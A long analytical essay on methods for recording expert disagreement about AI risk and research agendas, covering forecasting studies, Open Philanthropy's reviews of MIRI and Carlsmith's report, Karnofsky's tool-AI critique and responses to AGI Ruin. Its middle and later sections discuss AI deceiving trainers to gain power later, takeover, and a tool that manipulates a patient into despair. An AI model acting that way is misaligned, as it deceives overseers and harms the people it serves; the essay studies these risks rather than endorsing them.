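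As for worldviews, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on FRI's summary objected that this counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects; if it does so only for AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it likes. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a longer argument, whatever kind of argument they prefer. FRI would like to find out whether the difference appears in other debates. So far, worldview is a plausible explanation that the study didn't really test.

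### Conditional trees

FRI's volunteers had to invent cruxes while arguing about them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to get better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their method, the conditional tree, starts from an outcome, in this case AI causing human extinction by 2100, and works through earlier events that would make it more or less likely. They asked interviewees for events in 2030, 2050 and 2070, or in years of their own choosing, that would raise their estimate of extinction risk a lot and that they thought at least 10% likely. They also promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

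The team turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. It used these quick forecasts, along with other criteria, to choose a shorter list of questions to get about 20 minutes of thought each. It then compared 13 of its questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, such as whether an AI would pass a particular version of the Turing test. For events due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions.

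This comparison favours the interview questions because the eight superforecasters who scored the final list had also done the quick forecasts that helped to choose it, whereas the team chose the rival questions mainly for their popularity. The websites' users also weren't trying to predict extinction. The result shows that interviews followed by a filter can find better questions than selecting by popularity, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the interviews.

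In a sample of eight, one person's opinion can also dominate the average. The best question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut a substantial number of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It scored 3.55% of the maximum on average, but one superforecaster's answers scored 25%, because that person's forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found no significant difference between any two questions.

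Trees can also show how several cruxes combine, which the adversarial collaboration did not measure. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of four events, including AI accidentally killing more than a million people and experts concluding that extinction-level pathogens would soon be cheap to make. Their average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high as it is now if all four happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Several near-term events could together change a forecast a lot, even if each is a weak crux.

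All this took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could help write or filter the questions. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied AI assistance in an adversarial collaboration on a dispute in psychology, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. In an adversarial collaboration, opposing scientists design a decisive experiment together and can then run it, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A dispute about whether an interpretability method finds hidden goals is more like the psychology case, so AI assistance might be more useful there.

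### Catastrophe is not the merit of an agenda

Both FRI studies measured disagreement about AI risk in general. Yael and Blake could agree about the risk and still disagree about whether interpretability research would reduce it. A few of the questions are nearly about research. The median concerned participant would cut their risk estimate from 25% to 8% if somebody built a capable language model that never described violence and gave robust theoretical reasons why it never would. One participant said this would require very advanced interpretability. But the concerned participants would be less worried because researchers had succeeded, and that doesn't show which research a funder should have paid for.

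Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like in 2030, and didn't try to isolate its effect. For example, someone who expects AI regulation to reduce the risk might still become more worried on hearing that it had passed, because something frightening had probably persuaded politicians to pass it. That is a reasonable way to forecast, but a funder needs to know what would happen with and without the research.

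VOI also doesn't measure whether an answer would change a decision. As in Ruth's case, a person's beliefs can shift a lot without changing which agenda they would fund. A question with a lower VOI score could matter more if its answer led them to fund a different agenda.

These objections apply to the question FRI asked, and the method would work just as well with a different one. A harder objection to answer is that people may not know how they would update. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the evaluators' findings twice, in nearly the same words. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 40%, and the risk of catastrophe at 20% after a yes and 12% after a no. In the hour-long version, the chance of a yes was 25%, and the risk was 25% after a yes and 22.8% after a no. On whether AI would kill growing numbers of people in two incidents, the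 median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe after a yes at 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. A yes was a reason to worry more in the quick version but a reason to worry less in the longer one, although differences in wording could explain some of this.

People aren't much better at predicting how others will update. For the conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues asked five people who knew the concerned experts well to choose the questions those experts would find most informative. For the 2030 questions, their rankings ran opposite to the experts' own. A question the team had picked at random from the bottom half of the list came second.

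There is some evidence that people can predict what would change their minds. Every concerned participant predicted that a particular set of AI policies would make them less worried, and three of them did become less worried when governments and the public began to respond to AI in 2023. So they were probably right about the direction of the change. Their predictions of its size are less reliable, and VOI depends on the size. The only direct check is to ask the same people again once the answers are known, which for most of these questions means waiting until 2030.

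### Applying the method to one agenda

Cruxes about an agenda could have answers much sooner. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Leo Gao disagree about whether researchers should aim for near-complete explanations of neural networks. The organisers would first need a claim that both sides accept as a fair statement of the dispute, such as "by 2030, methods that aim for a near-complete explanation will find hidden goals in frontier models that less demanding methods miss". They would then recruit supporters and critics, including people who had left the field because they thought it was a dead end, a group that O'Brien and colleagues' survey mostly missed.

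Participants would then propose cruxes that researchers could settle within a year. One candidate is a blind test in which one team trains hidden goals into a model, and other teams use either an ambitious method or a cheaper one to look for them. Suppose that Ines supports the ambitious approach, Tomas is critical of it, and they give these invented forecasts:

| | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ambitious method wins the test | 50% | 10% |
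| Chance that the claim is true, if the method wins | 70% | 55% |
| Chance that the claim is true, if the method loses | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the claim is true, today | 40% | 10% |

Both sets of numbers are coherent. The test's VOI is about 30% of the maximum for Ines and 24% for Tomas. The two are 30 percentage points apart today. They would be 15 points apart if the method won and five if it lost. Their combined chance of a win is 25%, so the expected gap is 7.5 points, and the VOD is about 90% of the maximum. The VOD for real participants would probably be much lower, because Ines and Tomas agree closely about what a loss would mean. But a test that bears directly on the disputed claim is more likely to produce that kind of agreement than an event in 2030 is to settle what will happen by 2100.

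The organisers should ask each person directly for their forecast after a loss, because a mismatch with the figure calculated from their other forecasts would show that they needed to reconsider their answers. They should also ask what each person would fund. If Ines and Tomas both think the agenda deserves a grant when the claim has at least a 25% chance of being true, a loss would make Ines withdraw her support and a win would make Tomas offer his. After the test, the organisers could ask both of them for new forecasts and compare these with the ones in the table.

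## Commissioned reviews of a research agenda

Ines and Tomas could settle part of their dispute with an experiment. A funder deciding on a grant usually can't wait for one, so it asks people who understand the work for their opinions. In a commissioned review, a funder or an author chooses the reviewers, gives them questions and publishes their answers, usually with a reply. Reviews like these collect reasons from people who would never have written a critique unprompted. But whoever commissions the reviews also decides whose reasons are recorded and which work the reviewers read.

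The main public example dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded FRI's adversarial collaboration, assessed MIRI's agent foundations agenda.

### The agenda and its reviewers

Agent foundations is an attempt to work out mathematically what it means for a system to reason and make decisions well. Most of it is the "highly reliable agent design" research on Issa Rice's list of disagreements. MIRI's researchers studied the parts of a safe system that they couldn't design even in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter. One problem is logical uncertainty. If nobody has computed a very late digit of pi, a sensible reasoner should give a one-in-ten chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the answer already follows from mathematics. Another problem is reflection. A program that has to check a new version of itself before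 installing it is limited by Gödel's proof that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. The theory of impact is that developers who lack a basic understanding of how their system reasons will make design mistakes, some of them catastrophic, and that a good theory would prevent even mistakes nobody had thought of.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and reviewed five. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have worked on.

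The foundation then split the review between two groups. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student judged whether the papers were new, correct and difficult. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also judged whether the work would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's programme on AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The decision-makers and advisers then spent a day discussing the findings. One of the decision-makers, Holden Karnofsky, had published a critique of the same institute in 2012.

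The division made sense because few people were qualified to answer both kinds of question. A specialist in online learning can find an error in a proof without having any opinion about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows the questions on each group's form. Outsiders were asked how long a graduate student would need to get similar results. Advisers were asked whether the problem was real and how far the paper went towards solving it. They were also asked how the work was most likely to turn out relevant or irrelevant to future systems, which is close to asking for their cruxes.

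The document contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. The ratings in the last column compare each paper with other approaches to AI safety.

| Paper | Outside reviewers on quality | Advisers on promise for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection inside a theorem prover (software that checks proofs) | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
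| Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements ("inductive coherence") | Neither reviewer found the results very impressive | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Making predictions when the answers arrive after ever longer delays | An expert could replicate it in a couple of weeks, or a graduate student in a day or two | One of the same two ratings |

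The reviews of the first paper show why it was worth asking about quality and relevance separately. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but was unexcited about it as safety research. They expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and seldom prove theorems. If AI did rely on proving theorems, they thought it would probably take much longer to arrive, and there would be easier ways around the problem. The other adviser also doubted that the problem would matter in practice, but thought the case for the paper's relevance, given its assumptions, was stronger than for much other safety work.

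An outside reviewer of the second paper pointed out that the algorithm's running time grew as an exponential of an exponential, and that a decision-maker who stopped it early would not know how close its answer was to the final one. An adviser raised the related objection that a system could meet the paper's guarantee of eventually reasoning well and still be dangerously overconfident when its time to think is limited. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, a method that corrects a known tendency of some learning systems to overestimate how well their actions will turn out.

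One outside reviewer of the third paper believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays, but the other named a 2013 paper whose main theorem already covered some cases of them. They contradicted each other on a point that anyone could look up. If Open Philanthropy had asked only one specialist, it could easily have misjudged how original the third paper was.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning still dominates AI, so that scenario looks more plausible now.

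### What MIRI predicted and conceded

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict them. Soares (2016) published his forecasts and replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find the inductive coherence paper "meh", which is roughly what happened. He gave only a 10% chance of a good outside review for the theorem-prover paper, which got one. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delayed-prediction result incorrect. A reviewer found gaps in its main proof but thought the proof could be repaired. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

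MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the work. If that were entirely true, the reviews would contain no information about progress. But the theorem-prover paper did impress people, so the lukewarm reviews of the other two are at least weak evidence against them.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reason to discount the reviews. He expected that a solution usable in a real AI system would have a very simple core, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." If he was right, a result could be valuable even if a graduate student could derive it in two days. But a trivial result would get the same response from reviewers, so a funder needs another way to tell them apart. Soares suggested waiting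 to see whether MIRI built up a record of solving such problems.

Soares replied to 24 passages from the reviews and accepted much of the criticism. He agreed with nearly all of the review that found the delayed-prediction paper added very little. He thought that neither this paper nor the one on inductive coherence was especially compelling by itself. He found it interesting that the simplest methods from the two papers were incompatible, and that trying to combine them had led to a much better result called logical induction. In some other replies, he corrected the reviewers. One had asked why the paper did not use the simplest standard forecasting method, and Soares replied that its third section contained an example designed to make that method fail.

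Soares also thought that most of the specific objections missed the real disagreement. He agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that developers probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of the first systems smarter than people. He thought he and the advisers mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. These two disagreements are much better entries for a record of disagreement than the complaints about notation and running time, because a funder could accept every technical criticism in the reviews and still support MIRI if it agreed with Soares about both.

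The reviews also depended on which papers reviewers saw. A MIRI staff member later complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI had sent that was written for academic readers. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than for any of the others. A selection that favours new staff is a poor test of an institute's best work, though the two steps Open Philanthropy took in choosing papers were reasonable.

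### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, it instead gave $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy thought its own assessment could be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and at length, and expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the considerable time its senior staff had spent on the review. The size of the grant therefore reflects more than Open Philanthropy's opinion of the agenda.

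In 2017, Dewey published his own reasons for doubting the agenda. He accepted that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in designing an advanced system would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help developers build aligned systems, even if there were little other alignment research to rely on. After accounting for other research, he lowered this estimate to about 10%.

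Dewey's first reason was that he couldn't find a case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He also would have expected more AI researchers to champion the work if it were very promising. And he thought developers could probably train systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of, which would leave little for agent foundations to add.

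Dewey saw a weakness in the second reason. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was very good philosophy, but few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. AI researchers might be ignoring the rest of the agenda for the same reasons. He thought this was less likely, because the 2016 reviewers had described the papers thoughtfully and accurately, and he would have expected people put off by an unfamiliar style to be more dismissive.

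Soares replied that basic theory often shows researchers which tools to use, citing Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He also compared the mistakes he worried about to a small decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security problems. Another commenter questioned Dewey's comparison with the alternative, which drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Christiano's approach had received far less public discussion than MIRI's, so it might look more promising only because fewer people had tried to find its flaws. This is a good objection to any ranking of old and new agendas.

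Dewey wanted some of this research to continue, partly because few other funders were likely to support it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

That October, the foundation awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. It had made more grants in the field since 2016, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field, and it had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a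 real chance of being extremely valuable.

The 2016 process had not tested logical induction properly. It was one of the five results, but MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it. A single review of logical induction then helped to more than double the funding. That review was relevant to one of Dewey's doubts, because he had said he didn't know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind.

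Outsiders can't judge how much weight the new review deserved. In its grant announcement, Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher, quote the review, or say how many people it had approached before finding an enthusiast. One favourable opinion out of two would be stronger evidence than one out of twenty. The public can read nine detailed reviews that mostly criticise MIRI's papers, but only a short description of the one that helped secure the larger grant.

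Later grants relied even less on published reviews. MIRI received another $2.65 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* refers to the earlier pros and cons and explains that a committee's combined judgements determined the amount. In 2020, MIRI received $7.7 million. By then, Open Philanthropy had published the grant amounts but few new reasons for its view of agent foundations.

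### Reviewing an argument one premise at a time

The published reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report are about AI risk in general, but their format would also suit a research agenda, because reviewers had to estimate how likely each step of the argument was.

Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 and published it in 2022. Its argument concerns systems that plan, understand how they could gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Members of the MTAIR project later built the argument's six premises into their model. Carlsmith's own probabilities for the premises multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

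Open Philanthropy asked a varied group of people to review the draft and published 12 of the reviews with a table of each person's probabilities and main objections. The table below compares Carlsmith's numbers with those of two philosophers, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

| Premise (by 2070, if the earlier ones are true) | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
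| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% |
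| **All six** | **about 5%** | **3.5%** | **0.00002%** |

Tarsney and Carlsmith reached similar overall estimates but disagreed about most of the steps. Tarsney was more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding trillion-dollar failures and less optimistic about recovering from them. He was also less sure that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because people might have been wrong not to give the AI systems power.

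Thorstad's total is less than 1/200,000 of Carlsmith's, yet he was more confident that such systems would be possible. Most of the difference comes from the third and fifth premises. With Carlsmith's numbers for those two and his own for the rest, Thorstad's total would be about 0.7%. His written objections match his numbers. He wanted a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. Someone who wanted to change his mind would therefore start with those two premises rather than with forecasts of AI progress.

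Soares disagreed in the opposite direction in his review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. The table of reviews lists his own estimate as above 77%.

Carlsmith replied to some reviewers inside their own documents, so readers can see which objections he accepted. In one completed copy of Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the reviewer gives the third premise a probability of only 15%, and the next two 50% and 30%. The combined probability would be about 1% using these estimates and Carlsmith's numbers for the other premises.

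The reviewer had trouble seeing how a training process in which people consistently penalise violence and coercion could produce a system that tries to conquer the world. Trainers would have to reward increasingly terrible behaviour for a long time without noticing. The reviewer wrote that an exploding pair of trousers is possible, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce one by accident. Carlsmith liked the example, but replied that he was mostly worried that a system might behave well during training because it planned to gain power later. The trainers would then be rewarding the plan along with the good behaviour. He admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and that he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

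This exchange is more useful than the 15% alone because it identifies deception during training as a likely crux. The reviewer also recorded where the report had been persuasive, most of all in its explanation of why people might knowingly use a misaligned system.

The reviewer was less sure what "permanent disempowerment" meant, and whether it would include a world like the one in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith thought such a world could be a borderline case if it came about through voluntary trades that most people would have rejected on reflection. This ambiguity makes the reviewer's 30% estimate for disempowerment hard to compare with anyone else's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later rearranged the premises into a different set of claims, some easier to test, such as whether AI systems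 will know if they are in training or in use.

Some critics thought the format itself pushed estimates down. Soares argued it might be more natural to think of many routes to disaster than of one route with six obstacles. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought the report should have asked how likely humanity was to reach a state where the risk is very low, instead of treating catastrophe as something to avoid. Carlsmith agreed that splitting a claim into steps can mislead people, but replied that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added shorter versions of the argument, including some that started from the opposite conclusion, though he doubted they did much to remove the bias. In a follow-up, 21 superforecasters answered nearly the same questions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that they were also asked whether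 the product of their answers differed significantly from the estimate they would have given directly. This question is worth asking whenever the format is used, because a large difference means that at least one of the person's answers needs another look.

Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The same format could have clarified the dispute over agent foundations. Dewey's estimates already imply two steps: about a 20% chance that the mature theory would help if there were little other alignment research, and about a 50% chance that it would still be needed given the other research. Dewey wasn't sure whether he and Soares disagreed more about how useful the theory would be or about whether anything else would work. If Soares had estimated the same two probabilities, readers could have seen which it was.

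### Anonymous reviewers and interested ones

Open Philanthropy withheld the names of everyone who reviewed MIRI's papers, which probably made it easier for them to be blunt. One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", while admitting to having read their other papers carelessly. A funder benefits from hearing such criticism, which a professor might not have signed.

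Because the reviews are anonymous, readers can't check them for conflicts of interest. The adviser who reviewed the delayed-prediction paper listed research that they thought dealt with the problem better, including a paper by Christiano and several by Steinhardt. Both men were among the four advisers, so the reviewer may have been recommending their own work. The reviewer warned that the list was "very biased", and another reviewer disclosed that they were working on a related topic. Such disclosures help, but readers have to trust that every reviewer with a conflict disclosed it.

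Most of Carlsmith's reviewers signed their reviews. Readers can therefore compare Soares's 77% with his other writing, and take into account that he ran an institute whose case for funding depends on the risk being high. Signing also lets people ask a reviewer years later whether they still agree. But it can discourage people from taking part publicly. Two of the 12 reviewers are anonymous, and an academic economist wrote a review but declined to have it published in this format. The anonymous process was also incomplete because one of the four advisers did not give permission to publish. Readers can't tell whether the missing reviews were harsher than the rest.

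Conflicts of interest also affect the people who commission reviews. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and arranged the reviews of his report. When it assessed MIRI, it considered the institute part of its own community and well aligned with its values, and it let MIRI's staff read the write-up before publication. These connections could have made it too generous, but it published a harsh assessment of MIRI, and Carlsmith's reviewers included some who thought his estimate was more than ten times too high and others who thought it was more than ten times too low. This is better evidence of independence than any policy on conflicts, although it doesn't show that the selection of reviewers was balanced.

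Excluding everyone with a stake would have lost a lot of expertise. It would have removed Christiano, who was probably the adviser best placed to see what the agenda was for. He had his own approach to alignment, which Dewey considered a strong competitor to agent foundations, so he had an obvious reason to be unfavourable. But he had also thought about the problems for longer than the other advisers, and Open Philanthropy reported that he tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work.

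A funder can reduce the problem without naming anyone. It can publish how many people it approached, how many declined or withheld permission, and whether each reviewer works on a competing approach. It can also let the researchers under review choose one of the papers and one of the reviewers. That would have addressed MIRI's complaint about the missing paper and required very little of Open Philanthropy.

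## Open criticism, prize contests and point-by-point replies

A commissioned review contains only the opinions of people somebody thought to ask. Anyone can publish an open critique, so open critiques can raise objections that no funder would have paid for. But nobody has to answer them, and the people who write them tend to have spare time, strong interest and little to lose.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

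Four years before Open Philanthropy reviewed agent foundations, Holden Karnofsky publicly criticised MIRI, the institute behind that agenda, which was then called the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it.

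The institute wanted to develop "Friendliness theory", a way to give a superintelligent system goals that fit reasonably well with what people want, before anybody built such a system. Karnofsky put the chance that launching one would end in catastrophe above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory, because nobody could have tested it by experiment. He was also more than 90% confident that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would eventually look meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

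Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both work out which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, and the user decides whether to take it.

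If programmers can separate a calculation from the action that follows it, they can always choose to write a program that reports its result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a tool to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't tell it to bring about the result it calculates. If it needed more data, it could report that and let a person decide. He believed nearly all existing software worked this way or easily could, and he expected advanced AI to do the same. People could then use a very capable tool to help design a safe agent, which might make all earlier work on Friendliness theory obsolete. The institute could be increasing the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

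Karnofsky also said which objections were not cruxes for him. He had the usual doubts about whether AGI was close and whether it would be as powerful as the institute thought, but he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only problems. Many of the sceptics in the interview projects gave those same doubts as their main reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that "show the user the best plan" sounded simple only because it was in English. No program can check every possible plan, so it needs some way to decide which to consider, and a person may be unable to follow its reasons. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might have to take its word for it. Its designers could tell it to prefer plans that people understand and accept, but then it would have a reason to influence them. In one commenter's example,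 a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and close. This meets the request because the patient despairs and dies, which ends the disease without spending anything.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about existing software. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, and people overlook this because they mostly notice software that talks to them.

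Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered the rest of the critique in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent, because agents are more powerful. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought anyone reckless enough to launch an agent to gain power wouldn't use Friendliness theory either, so the remedy was to prevent such launches. That is a good argument against the institute's agenda, but it also means safe tools would solve less of the problem than the rest of Karnofsky's critique suggests.

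Later AI doesn't fit either side's picture very well. Language models began as something close to tools, and developers have since turned them into agents by letting them operate software and act on the results. Muehlhauser had expected commercial pressure to make this change. But the institute had expected advanced AI to have an explicit goal to maximise, and nobody wrote one down for these models.

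Both sides made concessions. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He also described new financial controls, introduced after two former employees stole about $118,000, more than a fifth of the institute's 2009 budget. Karnofsky admitted he had no tight case that the institute's work was worthless or harmful, and said this was because its arguments were too vague to refute. In the discussion that followed, he accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker if the institute aimed to reduce AI risk by whatever means worked best, but he thought such a broad mission required stronger evidence that its staff were exceptional.

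Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The institute gave him about 14,000.

Karnofsky did change his mind about AI risk, but he credits other things. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that his most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He had guessed that experts had a good reason and weren't bothering to argue, and the difference between tools and agents seemed likely to be that reason. As he got to know AI researchers, he concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. If his memory is right, a perfect refutation of the tool argument in 2012 might not have moved him much, because he would still have suspected that the experts knew something he didn't. His new view was about AI risk in general, but in the same year Open Philanthropy published an unenthusiastic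 assessment of agent foundations, in which he took part.

### One claim in three lists

Karnofsky's post was so long that one reader proposed a separate discussion for each objection. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the reader praised the critique but found the replies hard to track. A numbered list of claims makes this easier because a critic can say exactly which one is wrong.

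Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, is the best-known list of this kind in AI safety. Its 43 claims together are meant to show why AGI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had tried several times to write something better organised, but people came to him with different reasons for optimism and wanted different points answered first. He settled for what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

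Claim 3 is that people will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because somebody will eventually run a system intelligent enough to be dangerous, and if it is misaligned, it will kill everyone.

Paul Christiano published his own list of agreements and disagreements later that month, and put this subject first among the disagreements. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky was confusing this with the claim that researchers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected that second claim because researchers can study small-scale versions of the problem and find out which methods fail. He thought the harder problem was institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve alignment before going ahead.

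In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of the team then rated Yudkowsky's claims one by one. Every published comment on claim 3 begins with "mostly agree". Two members called the claim misleading and referred readers to Christiano's first disagreement. Another pointed out that the claim is a truism if "dangerous" means that failure leads to extinction. Someone else thought that getting alignment right the first time might largely consist of holding back a system's abilities until its alignment was right.

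Everybody therefore accepted the sentence, but several people objected to what readers might conclude from it. The team found that this happened with many of the claims, and wrote that it should have collected separate scores for whether a claim was true and for what it implied about the risk. Claim 3 is missing from the summary's lists of the most accepted, most rejected and most controversial claims, so a reader who saw only those lists wouldn't know that anyone disputed it.

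The team's disagreement about claim 3 also appears in its responses to claim 13, that many alignment problems won't appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. One member expected many problems to appear early and many others to appear only later. Another thought researchers could deliberately look for early examples, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards. A third mostly disagreed with the claim because they expected such demonstrations to come. The crux behind claim 3 is probably how closely failures in weak systems resemble failures in powerful ones. A funder could use the answer, because it affects the value of any agenda that provokes failures in today's models to study them.

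Karnofsky's first objection had relied on almost the same premise as claim 3, that people would be betting everything on an untested theory. However, he concluded that the institute should stop encouraging anyone to make the bet.

The team agreed most strongly with claims about the abilities of advanced AI, for example that human intelligence isn't an upper limit and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could easily take over. It disagreed most strongly with some claims about strategy. Yudkowsky thinks somebody will have to use AI for a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Most of the team disliked this framing because it suggests one drastic move by a small group. They thought people could end the period of greatest danger more gradually, perhaps through regulation and cooperation between companies.

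The team also listed its cruxes and some possible consequences for its own work. One crux was whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became good at deceiving people. The possible consequences included more research on monitoring what models can do and continued work on mechanistic interpretability. This makes the exercise one of the few records of disagreement about AI risk in general that its makers connected to research, though they didn't explain which ratings supported which project.

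As the team said, the eight volunteers don't represent the company. But some of the team's scepticism about Yudkowsky's conclusion has lasted. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, later told Wiblin that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems would end up with catastrophically different goals by default. He still thought the possibility was worth working on, as he had in his 2019 interview.

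### Segerie's case against interpretability

In August 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a critique of a single agenda, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". Neel Nanda had earlier listed about 20 ways in which interpretability research might make AI safer, and Segerie began by criticising that list. He said he had deliberately erred towards claims that were too strong, so that readers could dispute precise points. His main claims were:

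- Whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.
- Auditing a model for deception by reading its internals is out of reach.
- Humanity would still be in danger even if researchers solved interpretability completely.
- Interpretability could do harm by helping developers make models more capable.
- Too many junior researchers were choosing it over other technical safety work.

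These claims need different evidence. A comparison with simpler methods could settle the first, but the third would survive any technical result.

Yudkowsky had already made a version of the third. Claim 26 in *AGI Ruin* is that knowing a moderately capable system is planning to kill us doesn't tell us how to build a more capable one that isn't. In their published comments, the DeepMind raters mostly agreed with this but disputed its importance. One thought conclusive evidence of an existing prototype trying to kill people would dramatically change the debate about AI risk. Another hoped developers would use interpretability to supervise training, so that such a system would never exist.

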